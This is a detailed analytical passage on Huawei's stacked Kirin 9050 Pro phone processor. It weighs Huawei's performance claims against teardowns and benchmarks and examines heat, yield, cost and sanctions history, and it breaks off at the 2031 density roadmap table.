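The rise in memory costs in 2026 makes the comparison with earlier models even harder. Epoch AI says rising costs and short supply have led even Nvidia, the largest buyer of high-bandwidth memory, to reduce the memory planned for next year's flagship AI chip. Phones use a different kind of memory, but some of the same manufacturers make both and must split their capacity between them. Ahmad and Wagner found 16 gigabytes of memory in the larger Mate 80 model with the Kirin 9030. If memory rose by an assumed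 $5 per gigabyte, a phone like that would cost $80 more to make. In the cost model, replacing a flat Kirin with a stack of two N+3 dies adds roughly $60 to $120. A price increase of that size could therefore come from either the memory or the processor, and an unchanged price could mean that Huawei had absorbed both cost increases.

Folded chips in Huawei's cheaper phones would be better evidence of what they cost to make. Huawei could easily absorb an extra $100 per phone on a luxury model that sells in small numbers, but would find that very hard across tens of millions of mid-range phones.

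## What the first chip on sale showed

On 7 September 2026 Huawei launched the Kirin 9050 Pro in the Mate XT 2, a phone that folds in three and costs at least 19,999 yuan (about $2,970). On 1 October it announced the same chip for the Mate 90 Pro Max and the Mate 90 RS, the top models in its main flagship range. Until September, nearly every figure about LogicFolding had come from Huawei. Once the phones were in shops, outsiders could open the chip and run their own tests.

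### What the 42 percent gain measures

At the launch, Huawei claimed that the phone's overall performance was 42 percent better than that of its previous tri-fold, the Mate XTs, as T. K. Lin reports in *Huawei Mate XT 2 debuts Kirin 9050 Pro*. TrendForce's *Huawei, Xiaomi Unveil New Foldables on Same Day* (2026) reports that the Mate XTs has a Kirin 9020, and lists gains of 24 percent in single-core speed, 52 percent in multi-core speed and 142 percent in graphics. The Kirin 9020, a 7-nanometre chip, was already out in late 2024, when Fortune (2024) reported on a TechInsights teardown of it.

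The Kirin 9030 series came out between the two chips and moved Huawei from N+2 to N+3 without any stacking. Independent tests put the 9050 Pro about 20 percent ahead of the 9030 Pro in multi-core work. If the total gain since the Kirin 9020 is 52 percent, the earlier step contributed roughly

1.52 ÷ 1.20 ≈ 1.27,

or 27 percent. The two figures come from different tests, so the split is approximate, but more than half of the multi-core gain probably predates LogicFolding.

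The 42 percent also describes a whole phone. *Huawei launches high-performance Kirin 9050 Pro chip* (Li and Ma, 2026) reports that Huawei credits the gain to an "integrated approach", so software and other parts may have contributed. Such percentages are weak evidence about stacking. According to IT之家, Huawei claimed a 31 percent gain for the Mate 90 Pro Max over its predecessor, but also 27 percent for the standard Mate 90, which has an unstacked Kirin 9030.

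The Chinese technology site Leiphone (雷峰网) reported a more useful comparison, with the Kirin 9030 Pro, from a Huawei briefing in October (*首款韬定律逻辑折叠芯片量产，麒麟9050让华为旗舰手机玩出什么新花样？*). Huawei said the new chip's CPU was 25 percent faster, with a 12.7 percent higher clock speed, and its graphics processor was 40 percent faster. It credited both folding and a new generation of chip architecture. The graphics processor has twice as many computing units and twice as much cache as before, so its gain reflects added circuits as well as shorter wires.

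### What the teardowns found

Kurnal Insights, a semiconductor analysis group, published photographs of the chip's dies on 30 September. Geekerwan, a Chinese video channel that tests phones and processors, had a laboratory slice the chip open, then reconstructed its interior in 3D. Bùi describes the results in *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* (2026).

The chip contains two dies, each 11.13 by 10.84 millimetres, joined by a copper-to-copper hybrid bond. The upper die holds most of the computing circuits, and the lower one holds cache, input-output circuits and phase-locked loops, which generate clock signals.

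The measured die size supports Huawei's claim that the chip has 50 million connections. At a pitch of 1.5 micrometres, a die of 120.65 square millimetres has room for about 54 million, so the count is plausible if the bond covers nearly the whole face of the die. However, Huawei also supplied the pitch, so this only shows that its figures are consistent with each other and with the size of the real chip.

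Power and outside signals enter from below. Geekerwan counted about 80,000 TSVs connecting the chip to its substrate, the small board it sits on. They pass through the lower die to reach the upper one, and the transistor-free margins around them use up about 8 percent of the lower die's usable area. If that means 8 percent of the whole die, each TSV occupies about

0.08 × 120.65 mm² ÷ 80,000 ≈ 0.00012 mm²,

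or 120 square micrometres. A bond at a 1.5-micrometre pitch needs 2.25, so one TSV takes up as much room as about 50 bonds. The lost area is a real cost of stacking, though a modest one, and it falls on the less crowded die.

Bùi says SMIC made the upper die with N+3 and the lower one with N+2. IT之家 attributes the same claim to a social media user, @Taog_1575, who inferred it from the photographs. Neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed either process. Bùi also rates N+2 as roughly equal to TSMC's N6. That is probably too generous, because SemiAnalysis found that SMIC needed the newer N+3 to reach N6's density.

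If the attribution is right, Huawei has already taken the cheaper option of making the lower die on an older process. In the earlier cost model, that change cut the cost of a working stack to about $88. Intel's Lakefield combined two processes years earlier, although 快科技 called Huawei's combination a world first.

### Whether the chip really stacks logic on logic

The teardowns started a new argument. Huawei had presented LogicFolding as a step beyond stacked cache, but the photographs showed that the lower die was mostly cache and input-output circuits. Downing asked how much logic the chip actually stacks, and Bùi compared the concept to AMD's stacked cache.

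Each major block spans both dies, according to Bùi. In the fastest CPU core, most of the execution units, which do the calculations, are on the upper die. The core's level 1 and level 2 caches are on the lower die, directly beneath the units that load and store data. The graphics processor, the NPU, the image processor and the modem follow the same pattern.

Both descriptions of the chip are therefore correct. It consists of a logic die on top of a memory die, and Huawei has split each of the chip's processors between the two layers.

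AMD's extra die adds level 3 cache, a large shared store that a core uses when it can't find data closer by. A core typically waits 40 or more clock ticks for level 3 but only four or five for level 1, and at 3.1 gigahertz a tick lasts about 0.32 nanoseconds. Shortening the route to level 1 can therefore affect how fast the core runs, but a small saving in wire delay makes little difference to the much longer wait for level 3.

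Xu Songyu, who manages Huawei's phone chip products, said at the October briefing that typical critical paths run between the CPU core and its level 1 and level 2 caches, and that folding these circuits made room for a higher clock speed. 雷峰网 adds that a shorter path can help even if the cache gets no larger. The die photographs are consistent with this explanation, but they cannot show how many critical paths cross the bond or how much time each one saves.

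The evidence therefore supports Huawei's statement that it divides critical paths between layers. But the name LogicFolding overstates what the first chip does, because Huawei has mostly moved each processor's memory underneath its logic. Bùi's phrase "most execution units" allows for some logic on the lower die, but it isn't evidence that Huawei routinely splits individual logic circuits in two.

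### Why cache underneath helps with heat

When a core reads a value, the cache switches on only a few rows of memory cells, so most caches produce much less heat per square millimetre than the execution units above them.

In the earlier example of two stacked busy blocks, the silicon above them had to carry 2 watts per square millimetre. Replacing the lower block with cache that produces an assumed 0.1 watts per square millimetre reduces the total to 1.1. The lower layer's temperature penalty also falls, from 5 °C to about 0.5 °C, because less heat crosses the bond.

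This works best if most of the heat leaves through the top of the chip, where the busy circuits are. Moving the level 1 cache helps less because a busy core uses it on nearly every clock cycle, which makes it run hotter than the larger caches.

Moving the cache also makes the execution units harder to cool. On a flat chip, the cache sits beside them, and its cooler silicon draws heat away sideways. When the cache moves underneath, the execution units of neighbouring blocks can sit closer together, with less cool silicon between them. 快科技 reported that the stacked layout itself helps heat escape, but gave no measurement. The layout is easier to cool than two stacked hot layers, but that doesn't mean it is easier to cool than a flat chip at the same power.

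The Kirin 9050 Pro answers the practical objection that a phone chip built this way would overheat too badly to sell. Bernstein's warning in May was general enough to cover any stacked chip, so this working chip is a counterexample. It does not test the harder case of two busy layers, and 雷峰网 says Huawei's plans include folding more modules and exploring more layers.

### How fast it is against rival chips

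A week after the launch, Geekerwan published the most detailed independent tests, which it ran on the Mate XT 2. 快科技's *韬定律表现如何！麒麟9050完整性能测试* (2026) lists the scores from Geekbench 7, a new version of the widely used benchmark.

| Chip | Year | Single-core | Multi-core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple A19 Pro | 2025 | 3,421 | 10,099 |
| MediaTek Dimensity 9400 | 2024 | 2,520 | 8,571 |
| Kirin 9050 Pro | 2026 | 1,813 | 8,159 |
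| Apple A17 Pro | 2023 | 2,725 | 7,784 |
| Qualcomm Snapdragon 8 Gen 3 | 2023 | 1,987 | 7,126 |
| Kirin 9030 Pro | 2025 | 1,596 | 6,802 |

The Kirin 9050 Pro is much stronger in multi-core work than in single-core work. With all cores running, it beats the A17 Pro by 5 percent and comes within 5 percent of the Dimensity 9400. On one core, it is 33 percent slower than the A17 Pro and 9 percent slower than the Snapdragon 8 Gen 3, both three years old. Having nine cores to the A17 Pro's six helps the Kirin in a test that can use them all, but opening an app or loading a web page depends more on one fast core.

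The new chip scored 13.6 percent higher than the Kirin 9030 Pro on one core and 20 percent higher on all cores. The single-core gain nearly matches the 12.7 percent increase in clock speed. If the core ran at full speed in the test, it did hardly any more work per clock cycle than the older one, so folding helped mainly by allowing a faster clock. Both gains are smaller than the 25 percent Huawei claimed for the CPU.

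However, the core may not have run at full speed. 快科技 says the faster cores ran at reduced clock speeds during the test because Geekbench 7 had not yet been adapted to HarmonyOS, Huawei's operating system. It says the tri-fold's cooling also limited the chip, and estimates that true performance is 10 to 15 percent higher. The same article mentions a 15 to 35 percent loss of multi-core performance in daily use, but doesn't explain how that fits with the 10 to 15 percent estimate.

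Adding the full 15 percent would raise the Kirin's single-core score to about 2,085, just ahead of the Snapdragon 8 Gen 3 but still 23 percent behind the A17 Pro. Its multi-core score would rise to about 9,380, ahead of the Dimensity 9400 and 7 percent behind the A19 Pro. So the correction could raise the Kirin's multi-core rank, but its single-core performance would still be weak.

The NPU came close to its theoretical maximum of 70 TOPS, with Geekerwan measuring 67.7.

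### Power, temperature and long sessions

Geekerwan found that the CPU used over 30 percent less power than the Kirin 9030 Pro's at the same clock speed. This is the best independent evidence that folding saves power. 快科技 says neither the manufacturing process nor the CPU's internal design had changed much, so changes to process or design are weaker alternative explanations here than they were for the NPU, where Huawei added cores. SMIC may still have improved its N+3 process during the year in ways that let the transistors work at a lower voltage.

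The saving does not settle whether the core is easier to cool. Huawei reports that the performance core's footprint shrank to 62.5 percent of its old size. If that core's power fell by exactly 30 percent, then

0.70 ÷ 0.625 = 1.12,

and each square millimetre has to shed about 12 percent more heat than before at the same clock speed. Geekerwan's figure is for the CPU and Huawei's area figure is for one core, so this is only a rough estimate.

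The chip's multi-core efficiency curve, which plots speed against power, almost matched that of the rival Dimensity 9400, which TSMC makes on a 3-nanometre-class process. This is the most impressive result in these tests, because SemiAnalysis had found in June that the previous generation's Kirin 9030 Pro was even further behind its rivals in efficiency than in speed. The near match applies when work is spread across many cores, which lets each one run at a lower voltage.

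Geekerwan also found that the phone roughly matched Qualcomm's Snapdragon 8 Elite, another 3-nanometre-class chip, in gaming performance and used much less power throughout. Holding a high frame rate is some evidence against severe throttling, and lower power reduces the heat the casing has to release. But 快科技 does not name the games or give their resolution, the length of the sessions, the room temperature or the power in watts. These conditions could change the comparison, because a phone needs less power to draw the same game in less detail.

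The article also omits surface temperatures and any record of how the chip's speed changed during a long session. It reports peak speed and efficiency, but the heat objection is about what happens after ten or twenty minutes. The Mate XT 2 is also an awkward phone for judging the chip, because its body is as thin as 3.5 millimetres when unfolded.

A Mate 90 Pro Max would be a fairer phone to test. A good test would run the same demanding game on it and on a Mate 80 Pro Max for half an hour, in the same room and at the same screen brightness, and record frame rate, power and surface temperature. This would not measure the temperature of a hot spot inside the chip, but a sudden drop in clock speed while the casing was still cool would suggest that there was one.

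When reporters asked about heat in October, Xu said that shorter connections reduce the power used for communication. 雷峰网 commented that test results would still be needed to judge temperatures, hot spots and sustained performance under different loads.

### Bernstein's second look

Bernstein had warned in May about overheating, yield and cost, but in September it called the Kirin 9050 Pro an underestimated breakthrough and estimated that Huawei had cut its gap to Apple from about four years to about three, according to 快科技's *华为麒麟9050 Pro多核反超A17 Pro，差距缩至3年* (2026). Bernstein credited most of the progress to changes in architecture rather than smaller transistors.

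Its evidence included results from Geekbench 6, the previous version of the benchmark. In that test the Kirin also beat the A17 Pro in multi-core work, and it beat its own predecessor by about 20 percent. The Russian technology site iXBT (2026) adds that Bernstein put the chip about 30 percent behind Apple's newest, the 2-nanometre A20 Pro, and considered it comparable in performance to 4-nanometre-class chips.

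Neither report explains how Bernstein counted the years, but comparing multi-core scores gives the same numbers. Notebookcheck lists an average Geekbench 6 multi-core score of 5,869 for the Kirin 9030 Pro of 2025, close to the 5,661 of Apple's A15 from 2021, which is a gap of four years. The Kirin 9050 Pro of 2026 scores higher than the A17 Pro of 2023, which is a gap of three years.

In Geekerwan's single-core test, the A17 Pro was still 50 percent faster than the new Kirin, so by that measure Huawei is more than three years behind. The three-year estimate is reasonable for work that uses many cores but too favourable as a general description of the chip.

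Bernstein has not withdrawn its other doubts. Its September note still described yield and heat as engineering problems that Huawei has to keep working on as it mass-produces stacked chips. Bernstein could still praise the chip, because a processor can perform well in a phone and be difficult to manufacture. It had independent results on speed, but no more published data on yield than in May.

In October, Bloomberg reported that Qualcomm will license the patents behind LogicFolding. Qualcomm's Snapdragon chips compete with Huawei's, so the report suggests that a rival sees some value in the patents. But companies sometimes license patents only to avoid being sued, without planning a product. If Qualcomm makes a folded chip, it can order denser dies from TSMC, so its costs and yields would reveal little about SMIC's.

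### Whether use in top models means low yield

Huawei put the Kirin 9050 Pro only in its most expensive phones. The standard Mate 90 has a Kirin 9030 and the Mate 90 Pro has a Kirin 9035. IT之家 relays an inference that the yield of complete stacks may still be low, since Huawei would otherwise use the chip more widely. According to the same account, each die should have a better yield than the Kirin 9030 Pro's because it is smaller.

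The point about die size is correct, but the effect is small. At 0.5 flaws per square centimetre, shrinking a die from the Kirin 9030's 140 square millimetres to 121 raises its yield from about 50 to 55 percent. A stack of unsorted dies must also have a lower yield than either of its dies. Neither point is enough to determine whether the final yield is 20 percent or 60 percent.

The line-up is weak evidence about the chip's yield, because Huawei would have several reasons to restrict the chip even if the yield were good. Each explanation leads to different expectations about what happens next.

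| Why Huawei might limit the chip to top models | What would support it |
|---|---|
| Few stacks work | Long shortages even of the expensive phones, or cheaper versions of the chip with faulty cores switched off |
| Two dies cost too much for a cheaper phone | Plentiful supply of top models, but no folded chip in mid-range ones |
| SMIC has little N+3 capacity to spare | Shortages of Huawei's other N+3 chips as well |
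| Bonding lines are new and still expanding | Wider use within a year without a redesign |
| Huawei wants buyers to pay more for the best chip | The same pattern in years when its chips were not stacked |

Some evidence supports the last explanation. TechInsights' *Huawei Mate 80 Pro Max Teardown Confirms Kirin 9030 Pro* (2025) found that the previous year's top model "exclusively uses" the Kirin 9030 Pro, an unstacked chip. That phrase does not rule out that other phones used the chip too, so the precedent is partial. Still, phone makers commonly reserve their best processor for their most expensive models, and Huawei had reason to do so with a chip that was its main selling point.

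Cost is also a strong possible explanation. Even at the lower estimate of $88 per working stack, the chip would cost more than twice as much as the $37 flat Kirin in the earlier model. Poor yield raises the cost, so the two explanations overlap, but a stack needs two dies and would cost more than a flat chip even with perfect yield.

Huawei's comments are consistent with either view. Xu said that when the project began, the team did not know whether it could mass-produce folded chips at a high yield, and that its confidence grew as results met or exceeded expectations. Asked about the current yield, Xu gave no figure but said Huawei would improve it with its industry partners. The move from a tri-fold to the Mate 90 Pro Max is weak evidence against a very low yield, because Huawei would have had trouble supplying a second, more conventional phone if it could barely make enough chips for the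 first.

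## How far Huawei's record under sanctions supports the claim

People who expect LogicFolding to succeed often point out that Huawei has surprised its doubters before. Xiang Ligang, who heads a Chinese telecoms industry association, says the Kirin 9050 Pro shows that Huawei's design ability is still advancing despite its limited access to manufacturing equipment, according to Newsgd. But in May, Anshel Sag, an analyst at Moor Insights & Strategy, concluded from the same record that none of Huawei's chip breakthroughs had scaled. Teardowns, benchmarks and shipment figures for Huawei's earlier chips make it possible to check both views.

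### The Kirin 9000S of 2023

TSMC made Huawei's best processors until late 2020, when export controls stopped it. Huawei had been one of TSMC's largest customers and, with Apple, among the first to use its 5-nanometre process, N5, according to Ahmad and Wagner. Huawei then had to put Qualcomm processors in its flagship phones, and the controls allowed it only 4G versions. According to TrendForce's *Analysis of Huawei's Kirin Chip Revival and New Smartphones* (2023), the market at first thought the sanctions might leave Huawei in a dire position.

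In August 2023 Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro with a processor of its own, the Kirin 9000S. TechInsights opened the phone and concluded from features on the die that SMIC had made the processor. To identify the manufacturing process, its engineers measured the spacing of the transistors' gates and fins and of the lowest levels of wiring. The features were smaller than those of SMIC's 14-nanometre process but larger than those of 5-nanometre chips, so the team classed the process, N+2, as 7-nanometre.

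SemiAnalysis had already reported in 2022 that SMIC was shipping 7-nanometre chips made with an earlier version of the process, N+1. The Mate 60 Pro showed that SMIC could also use this class of process for a complex phone processor of 107 square millimetres. But that processor's predecessor, the Kirin 9000 of 2020, was made on TSMC's N5 process, so Huawei came back with an older class of process than it had used three years earlier.

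Large shipments followed fairly quickly. The research firm Canalys estimated that HiSilicon, Huawei's chip design arm, shipped 8 million smartphone chips in the first quarter of 2024, about half a year after the launch, according to Wccftech's *Huawei HiSilicon shipped 8 million smartphones chipsets in Q1 2024*. Samsung shipped 18 million in the same quarter and Apple 49 million. In the next quarter Huawei sold 11.6 million phones, 49 percent more than a year before, an increase that TechInsights' *Huawei Delivered Record-High Smartphone Revenue and ASP in Q2 2024* attributes partly to easing supply constraints.

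### The Kirin X90 and the 5-nanometre rumour

After underestimating Huawei in 2023, some observers overestimated it in 2025. Rumours spread that SMIC had used a new process equivalent to 5 nanometres to make the Kirin X90, the processor in a folding laptop Huawei launched that May. TechInsights' *Huawei Matebook Contains Kirin X90, using SMIC 7nm (N+2) Technology* (2025) found the same N+2 process as in the Kirin 9000S. TechInsights wrote in June that the new process, N+3, remained "elusive" almost two years after N+2 had appeared. N+3 appeared about six months later in the Kirin 9030. The X90 is little use for judging production volume, because laptops sell in much smaller numbers than phones.

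These two chips are better evidence of what Huawei can build than of whether it meets its own forecasts. The low expectations in 2023 came from the market and the high ones in 2025 came from rumours, rather than from Huawei. Even when it launched the Mate 80 Pro Max at the end of 2025, Huawei gave few technical details, according to TechInsights. For LogicFolding, it has published densities, clock speeds and dates years ahead, and there are few earlier forecasts of this kind to check. It met the first deadline, autumn 2026.

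### How the Kirin 9030 compares with its rivals

The Kirin 9030 did use N+3. TechInsights wrote in December 2025 that the process's performance was approaching that of 5-nanometre-class technology. Its analyst Rajesh Krishnamurthy was more reserved in 3DTested's *Huawei's latest mobile is China's most advanced process node to date*, calling N+3 "a scaled extension" of N+2. Ahmad and Wagner's density figures, which put N+3 at about 18 percent less dense than TSMC's N5, support the more cautious description. N5 is the process Huawei lost access to in 2020.

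The chip is further behind in speed than in density. The table uses ratios that Ahmad and Wagner report to compare the chip's fastest core with others on integer work, the whole-number calculations that make up most everyday computing.

| Core | Year | Work per clock tick | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9030 Pro, fastest core | 2025 | 1 | 1 |
| Apple M1 | 2020 | 1.35 | 1.57 |
| Arm C1 Ultra | 2025 | 1.45 | about 2 |
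| Apple M5 | 2025 | 1.6 | 2.7 |

The M1 core draws about as much power as Huawei's, roughly 4.5 watts, so Apple was getting 57 percent more work from the same energy five years earlier. The comparison with Apple's small efficiency cores, which handle background tasks, is worse for Huawei. One of them is 20 percent faster than Huawei's fastest core and draws only 1 watt. It therefore does

1.2 × 4.5 ≈ 5.4

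times as much work per unit of energy.

Ahmad and Wagner attribute the gap both to the older process and to Huawei's core designs, which are a few generations behind. Folding can partly offset the older process but does much less to make up for the core designs. Huawei's core does roughly as much work per clock cycle as Arm's Cortex-X2 from 2021. To catch up, Huawei would have to design a wider core, which handles more instructions at once.

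The flat chip's medium and small cores also could not hold their rated maximum clock speeds in tests, which Ahmad and Wagner take as a sign of limits on heat, power or stability. Any test of Huawei's folded chips should therefore record the clock speed they sustain.

Huawei's chips improved a good deal from one generation to the next. In two graphics benchmarks, the Kirin 9030 Pro was 70 and 79 percent faster than the Kirin 9020, though the latest Qualcomm and MediaTek chips were still 2.4 to 3.2 times as fast as it was. Ahmad and Wagner considered the 9030 Pro's overall performance similar to that of Android flagships from three years earlier, and its efficiency further behind. Lee (2026), in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*, reports similar findings, but possibly from the same teardown.

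The folded chip's clock speed rose more than Huawei's past results would have suggested. TechSoda notes that the previous three generations together gained only 0.15 gigahertz, while Kirin 2026 gained 0.35 in one step. Ahmad and Wagner list the Kirin 9020 at 2.5 gigahertz, compared with Huawei's 2.65, but even by their figure the last flat generation gained only 0.25.

### Who made the Ascend chips

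SMIC made all of those processors, but other companies made many of the AI chips that Huawei sold in the same period. Huawei's AI chips for data centres are called Ascend. Epoch AI cites a teardown that found logic dies made by TSMC and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix in the Ascend 910C, the leading model of 2025.

SemiAnalysis and Lennart Heim both estimate that Huawei illicitly obtained about 3 million Ascend 910B dies from TSMC in 2024, according to 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs*. Each 910C contains two logic dies, so that stock would be enough for about 1.5 million 910Cs. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced 800,000 Ascend chips of all kinds in 2025. The TSMC dies could in principle have supplied all of that production, so the 2025 total is poor evidence of what SMIC can produce.

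Die size helps explain why SMIC came to AI chips later than to phones. The 910B's die measures 665 square millimetres, more than six times as much as the Kirin 9000S. The simple yield model from earlier, with the 0.26 flaws per square centimetre implied by Epoch AI's assumption for N+2, gives

Kirin 9000S: e^(−1.07 × 0.26) ≈ 76 percent

Ascend 910B: e^(−6.65 × 0.26) ≈ 18 percent.

Switching off faulty cores would make some of the flawed AI dies usable, but the difference is still large. Huawei has since made its dies smaller, and Epoch AI thinks yield is the likely reason. The Ascend 950, Huawei's 2026 model, has two dies of about 400 square millimetres each. At the same density of flaws, about 35 percent of dies that size would be usable.

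A folded Kirin has about 242 square millimetres of silicon across its two layers. That is more than in the phone chips SMIC has already made by the million, but less than in the AI dies it began making much later.

Memory has also limited Huawei. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* expected that Huawei could make millions of chips within the year but would then run short of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that AI chips need. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*, relaying a Bloomberg story, says Huawei struggled to supply customers for much of 2025 and planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 is lower, at 430,000, based on how much foreign memory Huawei has left.

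Epoch AI also expects about 1.07 million Ascend 950s, which would bring the total for 2026 to 1.5 million, compared with 5.9 million AI chips from Nvidia. SMIC is likely to make far more dies for the 950 than it did for the 910C. This year's Ascend output is therefore the first test of whether SMIC can make large AI dies in volume, though limited memory supply could also cause a shortfall.

### Whether the phone chips have scaled

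Sag posted his criticism on social media on the day of Huawei's speech. *Huawei's 'LogicFolding' chip tech aims to close the gap amid US sanctions* (Lai, 2026) quotes part of the post. Sag argued that any solution a chipmaker finds has to scale to billions of chips, and that the economics "simply don't work out". He called the 2031 target "beyond ambitious" and said there was "no way they are just 3 years behind".

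On 13 October 2026 Xu Songyu told a meeting in Shanghai that Huawei had shipped more than 100 million products with Kirin chips since 2023, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Announces 100 Million Shipments for Products With its Kirin Chips*. VnExpress' *Huawei vượt mốc sản xuất 100 triệu chip Kirin* (2026) reports the milestone as 100 million chips. The two counts are about the same if each product has one Kirin, but the products may not all be phones, and the total includes cheaper chips such as the Kirin 8000 as well as the flagships.

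The number is Huawei's own, but it is plausible. About 12.5 quarters passed between the Mate 60 Pro's launch and Xu's announcement. At the 8 million chips a quarter that Canalys estimated for early 2024, Huawei would have shipped

12.5 × 8 million = 100 million.

Huawei's volume is still small by the standards of the largest chip suppliers, since it shipped fewer phones in three years than were shipped with MediaTek processors in the third quarter of 2024 alone. PhoneArena's *Huawei's HiSilicon chip unit shows stunning year-over-year growth in Q3* reports that 119 million phones with MediaTek processors shipped that quarter, along with 76 million with Qualcomm's.

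Sag's threshold of billions is too strict, though. Apple's chips clearly scale, yet Apple shipped 54 million iPhones in that quarter, and at that rate it would need more than four and a half years to reach even one billion. For a company that makes chips mainly for its own devices, a fairer test is whether it can supply those devices, and Huawei has largely passed it. Huawei led China's phone market in the second quarter of 2025 with 18.1 percent of shipments, according to the research firm IDC, cited in a press report reposted on SemiWiki. Huawei sells most of its phones in China (89 percent in the second quarter of 2024).

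Sag's point about economics is harder to dismiss, because the cost of each chip can't be worked out from shipments. However, Huawei's average phone price reached a record in 2024, so the company has room to absorb the cost of an expensive processor.

Sag's comment on the three-year gap was probably a response to the time between TSMC's and Huawei's target dates for 1.4-nanometre density. Whether he was right about the present depends on the measure. In manufacturing, N+3 fits the five-year gap that Bloomberg estimated in Fortune, because it reached N6's density about five years after TSMC began making N6 in volume. In single-core speed, the Kirin 9030 Pro was more than five years behind Apple. Three years was about right only for its overall performance against Android phones. Bernstein's later estimate, which put the folded chip three years behind Apple, fits multi-core scores and does not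 contradict Sag on manufacturing.

### What the 381 chips are

Huawei says it has designed and mass-produced 381 chips in six years based on the Tau Scaling Law, which is its broadest claim about its record. The Next Web's *Huawei unveils ‘Tau Scaling Law’ as China’s workaround for US chip sanctions* noted that the claim came only from Huawei and that the company had not itemised all the categories.

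According to He's May paper, the 381 chips entered volume production between May 2020 and May 2026 and serve the mobile, AI, automotive, industrial and infrastructure markets. That is one new chip about every six days. No company develops flagship processors at that pace, so most of the chips must be much simpler designs.

The definition of Tau scaling is also very wide. He's paper lists better transistor materials, shorter wires, improved memory layouts and faster links between computers as ways to reduce τ, along with ordinary shrinking. Almost any chip that is faster than its predecessor would qualify. The paper also makes a more modest claim than the company does. Huawei said it had based the chips on the law, whereas the paper says the case for the law draws on lessons from them. The modest version is more believable for the earliest chips, because the design of any chip that entered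 production in May 2020 must predate the six years of research that He describes.

According to Huawei, none of the 381 chips uses LogicFolding. He's paper lists the Kirin 9000S, 9020 and 9030 Pro as "planar", meaning flat, and described Kirin 2026 as still at the test-silicon stage in May. Some of the AI chips may use simpler stacking methods, which the paper includes in its plans for Ascend before 2030, but those methods join finished blocks.

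The news coverage makes it easy to mistake the 381 chips for tests of folding, as Towson did. Lai wrote that the new Kirins would be the first phone processors to "fully adopt" LogicFolding, which could suggest that earlier chips had partly adopted it. Caixin's *Huawei Targets 1.4-Nanometer Chip Performance by 2031 With New Design Architecture* (2026) described the law in terms of vertical stacking, so a reader could assume that every chip designed under the law was stacked.

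The total may also include chips that SMIC had no part in making. TSMC was still supplying Huawei when the six years began, and the Kirin 9000, which TSMC made on N5, went on sale in October 2020. The Ascend 910C also falls within the period. Huawei's figure counts designs, and He's paper does not break it down by manufacturer.

### Making a chip, making millions and matching the leaders

Much of the disagreement over Huawei's record comes from using one achievement as evidence of another. The table separates three of them.

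| Chip | Did it work as a product? | Did Huawei make millions? | Did it match the leaders? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9000S | Yes | Very likely, within about a year | No |
| Kirin X90 | Yes | Unknown | No, its process was two years old |
| Kirin 9030 | Yes | Likely, but no separate figure | No, about three years behind Android flagships |
| Ascend, to 2025 | Yes, with many dies from TSMC | Fewer than a million in 2025 | No |
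| Kirin 9050 Pro | Yes | Too early to know | Only in multi-core efficiency, against a 2024 rival |

The first column gives good reason to discount predictions that Huawei will be unable to build something. Huawei also did much of this work without Western design software. Ahmad and Wagner say a US trade blacklist has kept it from using the American tools, and it still shipped several generations of processors. This shows that Huawei has working tools for flat chips, but not that it has them for full folding.

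The last column gives much less support to the idea that Huawei will catch up. Huawei's chips improved every year, but so did everyone else's. Ahmad and Wagner conclude that China is "still advancing" without closing the gap with Intel, Samsung and TSMC. SMIC's progress has also slowed. N+2 appeared in a phone about a year after the first reports of N+1, and N+3 took more than two years after that. Two intervals are too few to establish a trend, but they show no acceleration.

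Huawei's production volumes are the hardest part of its record to apply to LogicFolding, because every Kirin it made in quantity before September was flat. If the folded chip follows the Kirin 9000S, Huawei should be making millions of them a quarter by about March 2027. Under the earlier yield model, with 0.5 flaws per square centimetre, supplying 8 million flat chips of the Kirin 9050 Pro's footprint every quarter would take about 9,400 wafers a month, while supplying 8 million stacks would take about 36,000, counting both layers. Huawei needs far fewer stacks while it keeps the chip in its most expensive phones, so strong sales of those models alone would not show that it could make folded chips for the rest of its range.

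## Whether the 2031 target and AI accelerators follow from the phone chip

Huawei wants to make a Kirin chip by 2031 with more than 400 million transistors per square millimetre and a clock speed of about 5 gigahertz. Its first folded chip, the Kirin 9050 Pro, has 238 million per square millimetre and runs at 3.1 gigahertz. Huawei also plans to fold its Ascend AI chips from around 2030. The phone chip makes both plans more believable, but the hardest parts of each remain untested.

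### What "1.4-nanometre equivalent" counts

The target is for footprint density, the number of transistors in all the layers divided by the area of the stack seen from above. Adding layers raises this density without shrinking the transistors. If one layer holds 100 million transistors per square millimetre, a second identical layer raises the footprint density to 200 million and a third to 300 million.

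He's May paper calculates the density of a single layer with a simple formula:

density = 2 ÷ (gate pitch × cell height)

Gate pitch is the distance from one transistor gate to the next, and cell height is the height of the rows in which designers place logic gates. The formula counts two transistors for every gate pitch along a row. Ahmad and Wagner measured a gate pitch of 57 nanometres and a cell height of 228 nanometres on the flat Kirin 9030, which gives

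2 ÷ (57 nm × 228 nm) ≈ 154 million per mm².

That is almost exactly the 155 million Huawei reports.

Real circuits don't fill every position in a row. A NAND gate, one of the most common logic gates, has four transistors but typically takes up three gate pitches, for which the formula would count six transistors. The Bohr metric, which Ahmad and Wagner use, allows for this. It is a weighted average of the density of a NAND gate (60 percent) and of a larger circuit that stores one bit (40 percent). By that measure, SMIC's N+3 process has about 114 million transistors per square millimetre. Huawei's method gives a figure about 36 percent higher, in line with the correction that Wu Zihao proposed in June.

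The same correction explains the rest of the gap between the two sets of figures. Ahmad and Wagner put Huawei's stacks at 215 million by 2030 and 295 million in 2031, which are Huawei's figures of 292 million and 400 million divided by about 1.36. The table applies the correction to the whole roadmap. Its densities for 2027 to 2029 are estimates that assume steady growth between Huawei's 2026 and 2030 figures.

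| Year | Top clock speed | Density, Huawei's method | Density, Bohr metric | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 2.75 GHz | 155 million | 114 million | On sale, flat |
| 2026 | 3.1 GHz | 238 million | 175 million | On sale, folded |
| 2027 | 3.39 GHz | about 250 million | about 185 million | Test silicon |
| 2028 | 3.71 GHz | about 264 million | about 194 million | In design |
| 2029 | 4.0 GHz | about 277 million | about 204 million | In design |
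| 2030 | — | 292 million | 215 million | Planned |
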